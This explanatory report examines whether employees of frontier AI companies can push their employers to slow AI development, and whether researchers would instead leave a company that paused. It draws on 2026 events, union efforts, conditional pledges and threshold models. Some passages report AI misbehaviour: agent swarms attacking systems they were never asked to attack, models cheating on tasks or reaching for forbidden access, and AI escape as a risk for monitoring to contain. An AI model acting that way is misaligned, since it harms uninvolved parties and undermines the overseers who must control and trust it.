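# How AI company staff push for and against slowing down AI development

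## What a company slowdown is and why researchers matter to it

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast an AI company makes its models more capable. It can be as small as delaying one training run by a few weeks or as large as stopping all such work. A pause is a slowdown in which a named activity stops for a time. The companies that matter most are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others, some of them Chinese. A slowdown is unilateral if one of these companies slows while its rivals carry on, and coordinated if several companies or countries slow together.

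The people who build the models can affect whether a slowdown happens. They can object, refuse work, sign letters or resign, and they can take their skills to a competitor. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of four companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if needed, and that by early September OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed pauses in some of their training.

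### What a company can slow

Building a model involves several activities, and a company can slow one of them while leaving the others alone.

- Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to the company's own statement, which StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reposted on the forum LessWrong.
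- A reinforcement learning run comes later. The model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was of this kind and lasted two weeks.
- Internal use starts when a company's own staff put a new model to work, often well before the public can. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported.
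- Public release is the step that customers see. Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations.
- Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The 14-day wait restricts it slightly. A stronger measure would be the legal "speed limits" on it that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislators to write.

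These measures differ a good deal in what they slow. A company that delays a release gives up revenue, but its researchers can keep improving the model in the meantime, so the delay may barely slow development. A pretraining delay leaves capability researchers (the staff whose work makes models more powerful) without the new base model they expected to work on. Restrictions on automated research may affect those researchers most, because they take away a tool the researchers use every day.

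Companies have so far kept to milder forms of slowdown. Amodei rejects stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first.

### Why slow down before the evidence is clear

Much of the argument for slowing in 2026 rests on signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable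 swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

The evidence on the speed of AI development is hard to interpret. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that the company was producing more code per person. But more code doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving faster, and the study also found that agents were producing output faster than people could attend to it. A company with such figures could be at the start of a runaway process, or it could just have become much better at writing software.

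The case for acting anyway is based on timing. Suppose, for illustration, that the next generation of models takes six months to build and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The intervals are 6 months, 4 months, about 2.7 months and so on, which add up to 18 months. An observer who waits for three generations to be sure of the pattern has waited nearly 13 months, and every later generation arrives in the remaining five or so. In practice, chip shortages and the time that experiments take would break the pattern, probably early. But if progress compounds, the evidence still becomes convincing at about the time when little time is left to act on it.

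But a company that slows down over a false alarm loses time against its competitors. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can also slow down too early to learn much. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show much about the dangers of later ones.

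Companies also face strong commercial pressure not to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October filing for its share sale to mean that Anthropic was telling investors its core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, except by letting in outside evaluators. Despite this pressure, Anthropic delayed pretraining on its own the following month, so the filing was an imperfect guide to its actions.

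### Who decides

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors. According to Anthropic's primer on its own governance, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage the employees. The chief executive would normally decide whether to delay a training run. The board can object and, as a last resort, replace the chief executive, and shareholders can replace the board. Researchers' only formal place in this chain is at the bottom, as employees.

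Anthropic's governance differs from that of a standard company. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That gives directors some legal room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that general vote through a single special share, so investors who bought on the stock market have very little say over the pace of development. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company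 as saying that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

Employees other than the founders also get a special class of share, which carries votes on a limited set of matters and no claim on profits. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving staff tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, and Mowshowitz reads the final arrangement as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, staff have more formal power than they do at most companies, but they share it with the founders, and it falls far short of a staff vote on when to begin a training run. Employees mostly have to rely on informal means to change that kind of decision.

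### What researchers supply

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ thousands. These totals include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't work on training runs, so considerably fewer people could delay the next model by leaving. Besides capability researchers, the companies employ safety staff, who work on alignment (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring, misuse and policy.

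Anthropic has enough cash to outbid almost anyone for a given engineer, but it cannot quickly replace what a group of experienced researchers knows. Its personnel expenses came to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner reports that the company expected to retain about $117 billion from its share sales, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due within twelve months.

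Part of that knowledge is unpublished, because frontier AI companies keep most of their training methods secret. Knowing what failed is at least as valuable as knowing what worked. A newcomer with the same chips but without that knowledge would spend money repeating many of the failures. Some of this know-how is in internal documents, but a good deal is in people's heads.

Researchers also decide which experiments to run. Even a rich company has too few chips to try every idea, and a bad choice can waste weeks of computing. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation, because AI agents now do more of the implementation. The finding covers hiring across one company and is little evidence of how long judgement will stay scarce.

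Researchers also matter because those who run training and tests can notice warning signs, such as a model cheating on a task or trying to access systems it should leave alone, well before any regulator or journalist. In the incidents of summer 2026, outside groups such as the evaluator METR investigated afterwards. Amodei has proposed that companies give permanent outside evaluators "employee-like access", which suggests that an ordinary employee can see much more than an outsider. If the people best placed to notice a problem leave, a company may lose the information that would have justified slowing down.

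### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for this situation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members or customers of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). The two support each other up to a point, because a complaint from someone who could easily leave carries more weight than one from someone who can't.

But easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railways performed badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. The lost revenue did not force the railways to improve either, because the state covered their losses. Loyalty, the third term in his title, matters because it keeps dissatisfied people inside long enough to argue.

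Anthropic's origin fits the pattern. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders did so mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough. Personal conflicts reportedly played a part too. OpenAI lost some of its most committed internal critics, and the company they founded became a competitor with a market value of around $1 trillion by November 2026. The founders needed a great deal of investors' money to build it, so the case does not prove that know-how alone is enough to create a strong rival. It does show that a researcher who leaves can make a rival stronger, whereas a freight customer who leaves a railway takes only their business.

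Where researchers go therefore matters as much as the fact that they leave. A researcher who quits AI altogether removes some capacity from the field, but one who moves to a faster company may leave the field's total capacity unchanged and shift some of it to the employer least inclined to slow down.

### How staff are paid in shares

Much of a researcher's pay at these companies comes as shares, or as rights to receive or buy shares later. Staff normally earn them on a schedule, a process called vesting. A common schedule in the US technology industry lasts four years, and nothing vests until the end of the first year.

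An employee whose grant of 4,000 shares vests over four years keeps 1,500 shares and forfeits 2,500 if they leave after 18 months. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic first sold stock to the public, the shares they keep are worth $124,500 and the shares they forfeit are worth $207,500. A rival that wants to hire them can offer a new grant to replace the forfeited shares.

Staff who own shares in a private company usually can't sell them until the company arranges a sale. Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026 (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), but a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling after a listing, still covers most of its shares. Employees, former employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Further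 batches, which include investors' holdings, become available from December 15 and over the next year. OpenAI has not listed yet but is expected to in 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

This kind of pay can work for or against a slowdown. Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay, even through a decision they dislike, and a direct stake in the company's value, which a long unilateral slowdown could reduce. Once staff have sold enough shares, they have less reason to stay. Anthropic's listing created hundreds of millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026). A millionaire can afford to resign on principle, or to leave for a rival out of boredom.

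### Three views of staff power

One view is that staff can slow AI development at their own company. A frontier AI company cannot train its next model without them and cannot replace them quickly, so their objections and threats to leave should influence executives. On this view, staff pressure is one of the few things inside a company that can counter the commercial pressure to move quickly.

A more pessimistic view is that the same dependence on researchers will hurt any company that slows down alone. Most capability researchers joined to build powerful models, so if their employer stops, many will move to a company that hasn't. The result is talent flight, in which enough skilled people move to change the companies' relative strength. An executive who foresees this may decide not to slow down.

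These two views are compatible, since researchers might be able to restrain a reckless company and also be likely to leave a cautious one. A third view is that researchers matter little either way, because investors, competitors and governments set the pace and automated AI research is steadily reducing the number of people a company cannot do without.

Much of the disagreement is about what researchers want, whether enough of them would act on it together when their pay depends on staying, and where they would go if they quit. If rivals also slowed down, researchers who quit would have few faster places to work. Whether researchers stay also depends on the length and kind of slowdown. People who would stay through a two-week pause in reinforcement learning might not stay through a year without pretraining. How much any of this matters depends on how long a company would take to recover from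 losing researchers, which is the factor automation is most likely to change.

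## The view that staff can make a company slow down

The argument that staff have power over their company starts with how hard researchers are to replace. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two employees who support a union at Google DeepMind's London office, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October. They argued that talent is scarce, and that the technology changes so fast that new staff might learn one model only for another to replace it. DeepMind's personnel department reportedly worries so much about losing people that the company hasn't had layoffs in years. Liguori said AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people to maintain them continuously, though she added that no strike was close.

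The DeepMind employees want to organise now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too. So even the people who hold this view think staff may not keep their power. As campaigners, they also have a reason to exaggerate it. A growing company may avoid layoffs for other reasons.

Supporters differ on how many people it would take. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes trying, as a research scientist, to stop Google's work for US immigration enforcement and then a Pentagon contract. He judged that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, because a few stars drive each team. But he thought that if ten of these stars were ready to quit, the business would suffer and the chief executive might listen.

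### Refusing work

A researcher can refuse particular work without giving up the job. Liguori tried this alone. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. The contract stayed in place, and she resigned six months later. Refusals could delay a training run only if some of the people refusing did work that nobody else could take over, and enough people refused at once that managers couldn't reassign their tasks.

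DeepMind's organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse projects on ethical grounds without risking dismissal. On November 12, two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes between employers and unions, to trigger a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of staff covered at about 1,000, and Steinhorn at 1,200. The organisers mainly want staff to be able to refuse work on automated killing and surveillance. A right to refuse any work that makes models more capable would be far broader, and DeepMind already argues that staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which projects they work on.

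### Raising the cost of recruitment

Job candidates can also put pressure on companies they turn down. When new hires say they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, its chief executive, Amodei, asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He wrote in November 2026 that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. He calls the wider process a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff, customers and good press spreads safer practices through the industry.

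Amodei's evidence is his own experience. He mentions that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, but he names no practice, rival or case in which a rival changed its policy. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. And Amodei has an obvious stake in the theory, since it implies that Anthropic's success makes its competitors safer. A proper test would follow one practice through several companies' dated policies and check whether the complaints from candidates came before the policy changes.

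The mechanism is still plausible, since a company that keeps losing good candidates for the same stated reason can easily win some of them back by addressing that reason. It is less clear whether this would work for a slowdown. Candidates would have to prefer an employer because it was slower, and those who most want to build powerful models may prefer a faster one. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, which implies that a company that slowed down enough to lose its lead would lose some of its influence over the others.

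### Informing others and threatening to leave

Staff can take what they know to people with authority over their managers. A board of directors has that authority but relies heavily on what executives choose to report. An engineer who tells directors about a failed safety test gives them a reason to ask for a delay. Governments can do more, because they can bind every company at once and so remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Employees made similar appeals in their open letters of 2024 and July 2026. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak.

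When Anthropic went to court against the Pentagon in March 2026, employees of rival companies filed a brief supporting it. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual show of solidarity. Employees' appeals to directors, officials and judges depend on those people being willing to act.

Finally, staff can threaten to leave. The threat is stronger the more losing them would hurt the employer compared with conceding. Once they have left, the employer gains nothing by conceding, except perhaps keeping others from following. The threat is therefore most effective before anyone carries it out, and more so if many people make it together. OpenAI's staff made such a joint threat in November 2023, though they wanted their dismissed chief executive back and were not asking for a slowdown.

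### Military contracts as a precedent

Staff have used most of these methods against military contracts, where the results are easier to see. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) described the decision as a response to the protest. Google then published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

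The concession was narrower than it first looked. Work on Maven continued for another nine months, and Greene's division kept pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. The organisers told signatories that Greene had also ruled out similar contracts, according to an email seen by Bloomberg News (*Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*, 2018). But The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not committed to giving up other military AI work. In February 2025 the company dropped its weapons pledge.

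A second dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter urging their own leaders to refuse those uses too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total later approached 900. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder.

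OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon hours after the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Several OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the deal, and the company's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, left. Within days the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and reopened it. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that the new terms would rule out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers, and would bar military intelligence agencies from using the service without a further change to the contract. The new terms did not cover autonomous weapons. Staff were not the only source of pressure, since The Decoder noted that customers were cancelling their accounts and switching to Claude at the same time.

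Google's staff got less. In April, more than 600 of them, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the company to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google agreed to a deal within days. The letter eventually collected around 1,000 signatures, and a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026), but Google kept the deal. Lawyers who compared the published terms thought Google's were looser than OpenAI's.

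Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. Three chief executives within Google had never replied to his earlier email about immigration enforcement. This time he wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, passed it to policy staff, who still had it when Google signed. Turner also asked Dean to use his leverage, since he thought Dean's departure would be a disaster for Google. Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that he pressed Google to refuse its own deal. Turner points out that outsiders can't check this, because he does not quote private conversations. Dean left in August to found a company, and nothing public connects his exit to the Pentagon. The idea that ten stars could stop a deal by threatening to leave remains untested, because no such group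 is known to have made the threat.

Staff won outright only when Google had little to lose by giving in. They won in 2018 but lost in 2026, by which time Google held a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and had deployed Gemini to 3 million military personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that layoffs had weakened workers, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic was being punished for refusing.

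### Is a contract like a training run?

A contract is in several ways an easier target for staff than AI development itself. Google could drop Maven and keep almost all of its business, but a company that stops pretraining risks its main product and the value of its employees' shares. Most of the people who signed against Maven didn't work on it, so they gave up little by winning, whereas capability researchers who press for a slowdown are asking to halt their own work.

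Staff can also tell more easily whether a contract has ended than whether development has slowed. A slowdown is a matter of degree, and a company could announce one while moving the computing power to another project with much the same purpose. A competitor may step in in both cases, but a rival that takes over a military contract gains a customer, while one that keeps training after another company stops may gain a lead in the technology itself.

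Staff may in one respect have more power over training than over sales. Google could sell the Pentagon an existing model despite researchers' objections because they had already finished their part of the work. But it can't build the next model without them, at least for now. A refusal to train therefore has more practical force than a petition against a sale, if enough researchers want to refuse.

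OpenAI's change of terms in March is probably a better guide than Maven to what staff could win. The company kept the deal but accepted limits on it. The equivalent in AI development would be a condition on internal use, a delayed release or a short pause in one kind of training, all of which are much smaller concessions than stopping.

### Why willing people may not act

Even if many researchers wanted a slowdown, they might never act together. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained how this can happen by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. People have thresholds because acting alone is more dangerous than acting in a crowd. In a teachers' strike, for example, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds because they are easier to fire.

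Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one person acting and joins. Two people are now acting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first participant still acts, but nobody is willing to be second. Two people are waiting for two others to act, and everyone else is waiting for more. The action ends with one participant, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

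Granovetter wrote the rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when r(t + 1) = r(t), meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already acted. This happens at 100% in the first crowd but at 1% in the second, because one person acting doesn't meet anyone else's threshold.

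An outsider therefore can't infer what people want from what they do. The second crowd looks content apart from one troublemaker, yet its members are almost as willing to act as the first crowd's. By the same logic, the fall from 4,000 signatures at Google in 2018 to about 1,000 in 2026 does not show that fewer employees objected. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some employees hadn't heard of the letter. People can't respond to numbers they never see, so closing internal forums makes a cascade less likely even if nobody's opinion changes.

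The example probably overstates how fragile real groups are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, presumably because someone occasionally acts before the usual number of others have. Unlike a crowd in a square, AI staff have an employer who can alter their thresholds. Large grants of unvested shares raise them, as does a visa that depends on the job. A researcher who has already sold enough shares to retire has a lower threshold, more like the teacher with tenure.

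### Pledges that depend on numbers

A conditional pledge means that no one has to act first. A researcher who signs "I will if 200 others do" doesn't have to act until 201 people have signed, and then they all act at once.

In Granovetter's second crowd, a pledge that takes effect at three signatures would be enough to get all 100 people to act. The person with threshold 0 can sign, and so can the two with threshold 2, because each of them knows that two others will act at the same moment. Once those three act, the person with threshold 3 joins, then the one with threshold 4, and so on. In general, a pledge set at some number works if at least that many people have thresholds below it. It only helps people who are already willing to act if enough others do. Organisers also have to guess the right number, and signers have to keep their word. A variant called a dominant assurance contract pays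 signers a small sum if the total falls short, so that people have a reason to sign even when they expect the pledge to fail.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that AI company employees pledge to "walk away from [their] work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier AI company sign. The proposal leaves both numbers open. It suggests seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety projects. Until the pledge took effect, a website would keep signers' names secret and publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company.

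Requiring N signatures from each company guards against a unilateral slowdown, but it also means that nobody stops work if one company falls short. The proposal gives 27, 98 and 125 as sample counts for three companies. If N were 100, only the third would have enough signatures, and none of the 250 signers would stop work. If a combined total of 200 were enough, all 250 would stop, but the first company would lose only 27 people and could gain ground on the other two.

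The proposal's author acknowledges other difficulties and knows of no risk-free way to confirm where signers work without alerting their employers. Staff on some US visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The author planned to survey employees first to find out whether any version would appeal to them, and was looking for somebody else to lead the project. Even if the pledge failed, the number of people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than the number willing to sign a statement.

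### What ten people can do

A few committed employees may be able to reduce the danger without persuading most of their colleagues. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a company that is in a hurry and says it takes AI risk seriously but doesn't. Ten of its staff are seriously worried about misalignment but have little influence. Their best hope is to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

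Shlegeris, who works at the safety research group Redwood Research, thinks even a team of ten would be much better than none. He thinks it could gather concrete evidence of risk, put in place measures that make it harder for an AI to escape or cause other serious harm, and do research towards a model that people could trust with more responsibility. The measures would have to use few resources, perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and barely inconvenience anyone else, because managers would reverse anything that slowed other teams' work.

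Other researchers replied that he was too optimistic. One thought that almost every useful safety measure affects someone else's work, and that such a team might get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. This researcher thought ten people picked for skill and political sense might achieve something, but ten typical safety researchers probably wouldn't. Others warned that the company might keep information from the team or stop hiring people who shared its concerns.

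Shlegeris's plan is mostly meant to make fast development less dangerous, and a team that must not slow anyone else's work can hardly slow the company directly. The team is most likely to cause a slowdown by gathering evidence that could persuade executives or a government to act. But a company that doesn't want such evidence can block its publication or stop the research, and ten people without allies would struggle to prevent that.

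## The view that researchers would leave a company that slowed down

Researchers' bargaining power can also make a slowdown expensive, if enough of them would rather leave for a company that keeps going.

The argument has five steps:

1. Capability researchers want to work on the most advanced models.
2. A unilateral slowdown takes that work away from them while it continues elsewhere.
3. Rivals have the chips and the money to hire them.
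4. The researchers take what they know to their new employer.
5. The field as a whole therefore slows very little, and the cautious company loses influence over it.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay published after OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, sets out most of this chain. Its author expected a sudden pause in training frontier models to cause weeks or months of stress. Senior people would have to change roles, others would have little to do, and some might lose their jobs. The author thought the backlash could be as large as the one over Sam Altman's dismissal. It would start among the people who train frontier models, who could rally their colleagues because they tend to have high status and long service. If they left, their inside information and specialized skills would speed up rivals that hadn't paused.

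The author also worried about what would happen if a company paused because its models had become dangerously capable. If its researchers then joined a company whose models were still below that level, they would help it get there, and the second company might not stop. Ideally, then, the researchers would stay even if their employer had no work for them.

This argument is based on incentives and supported by one analogy. The author admitted knowing "approximately nothing" about how AI companies govern themselves, and assumed that they had basically no plans for a pause. The analogy is imperfect because OpenAI's staff were not threatening to leave over a slowdown.

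### Losing staff and losing the lead

Most people who say that one company can't slow down alone point to competition from rivals rather than the loss of researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought a company that slowed down alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. The employees who signed that month's open letter cited "intense competitive pressure", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although all would do better by cooperating.

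Even if every researcher stayed, a company that stopped all development for six months would end up with models six months behind where they would have been, and customers and investors might go elsewhere. Losing researchers can set the company back further, even after training resumes, because those who left won't necessarily come back. It can also speed up rivals. Better pay or interesting alternative work might keep researchers at a paused company, but it wouldn't protect the company's lead.

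Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026, has come close to combining the two arguments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that a unilateral pause in that year's political climate would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that it would galvanise other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. He mentioned recruitment only in passing and didn't say whether the recruits would come from Anthropic.

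Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity, so they would not be looking to slow down together. If he is right, those companies would probably be the most eager to hire a paused company's researchers. He supports the last step of the chain as well, since he thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. A company that has fallen behind can seem to want a slowdown for its own benefit.

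### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic is an obvious case for examining the staff argument in practice, because it once promised to pause unilaterally and then withdrew the promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. That promise covered money, security work and partners' access to existing models, but not what the researchers would do during a pause.

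The pledge was never absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points to an escape clause that Anthropic broadened in the policy's second version. The clause let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

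Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. For example, it cited the view of RAND, an American research institute, that it is currently impossible to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the most capable state hackers.

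Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, gave a similar explanation to TIME, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Karnofsky added that the pledge had put Anthropic under enormous pressure, when assessing risks, to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have obliged the company to slow down or pause, at great cost. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

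None of these explanations mentions researchers leaving. People at Anthropic may have worried about it anyway, since a company that said publicly that its staff would quit during a pause would encourage recruiters to approach them. Losing the "ability to do safety research" could also include losing the people who do it. But the stated reasons are enough to explain the decision, and there is no public evidence that fear of researchers leaving caused it.

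Anthropic kept some narrower commitments to delay. One applies if the company has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then hold back development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Such a delay could end early if researchers left for a rival, because the methods they took with them would help the rival catch up.

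Williams and Freund thought the abandoned pledge had been valuable, because a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted collective action. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Karnofsky predicted that no frontier AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training since then, but only for weeks.

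### An illustrative pause

A made-up example can show how much it might matter if researchers left. Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers and hires no new ones. Each month, 1.5% of the remaining researchers leave in normal times, and 4% leave during a pause in all capability work. After m months, the company has 1,000 × 0.985^m researchers if it carries on and 1,000 × 0.96^m if it pauses.

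After six weeks (counted as a month and a half), 941 researchers remain with the pause and 978 without it, so about 37 more people have left. After twelve months, 613 remain with the pause and 834 without it, a difference of about 221.

Suppose that the pace of research varies with the number of researchers to the power 0.3 while computing power stays fixed. Doubling the staff would then make research only about 23% faster, because twice as many people would be sharing the same chips. After the year-long pause, the company resumes research about 9% slower than it would otherwise have been ((613/834)^0.3 ≈ 0.91). If a rival with 3,000 researchers hires all 221 of the extra leavers, its research becomes about 2% faster ((3,221/3,000)^0.3 ≈ 1.02). After six weeks of pausing, the company is only about 1% slower, and the rival gains less than half a percent.

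These losses delay a company far less than the pause itself does. A company that is 9% slower needs about five extra weeks to do what used to take a year, but the pause has already delayed it by a full year. On these numbers, executives should worry far more about losing their lead than about losing staff.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a milder slowdown, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, during which other research continues. He estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. A pretraining delay would probably cause fewer departures than a complete stop, because researchers would still have most of their work. If it caused as many, the departures could set the company back as much as the delay itself. In the invented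 example, the staff lost in six weeks would set the company back about four days in each later year.

When losses are small, the proportional loss of speed is roughly the exponent times the number of months times the extra share of staff who leave each month. In the year-long example, that is 0.3 × 12 × 0.025, or 9%. The company's size doesn't affect this percentage, and doubling any of the three numbers roughly doubles the loss. The table changes one assumption at a time in the same example.

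| Assumption changed | Extra departures | Loss of speed on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 221 | 9% |
| 2.5% leave each month of the pause | 96 | 4% |
| 8% leave each month of the pause | 466 | 22% |
| Exponent of 0.1 | 221 | 3% |
| Exponent of 0.6 | 221 | 17% |
| Each extra leaver did the work of three who stay | 221 | 20% |

The departure rate is probably the hardest of these to predict. It might fall after a few months, once the people most eager to leave have gone. It might also rise, because Granovetter's thresholds apply to leaving as well as protest. A researcher who would stay if her team did might leave once half of it has gone. The most talented researchers would also get the best outside offers, which makes the last row of the table more realistic than the first.

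### People and computing power

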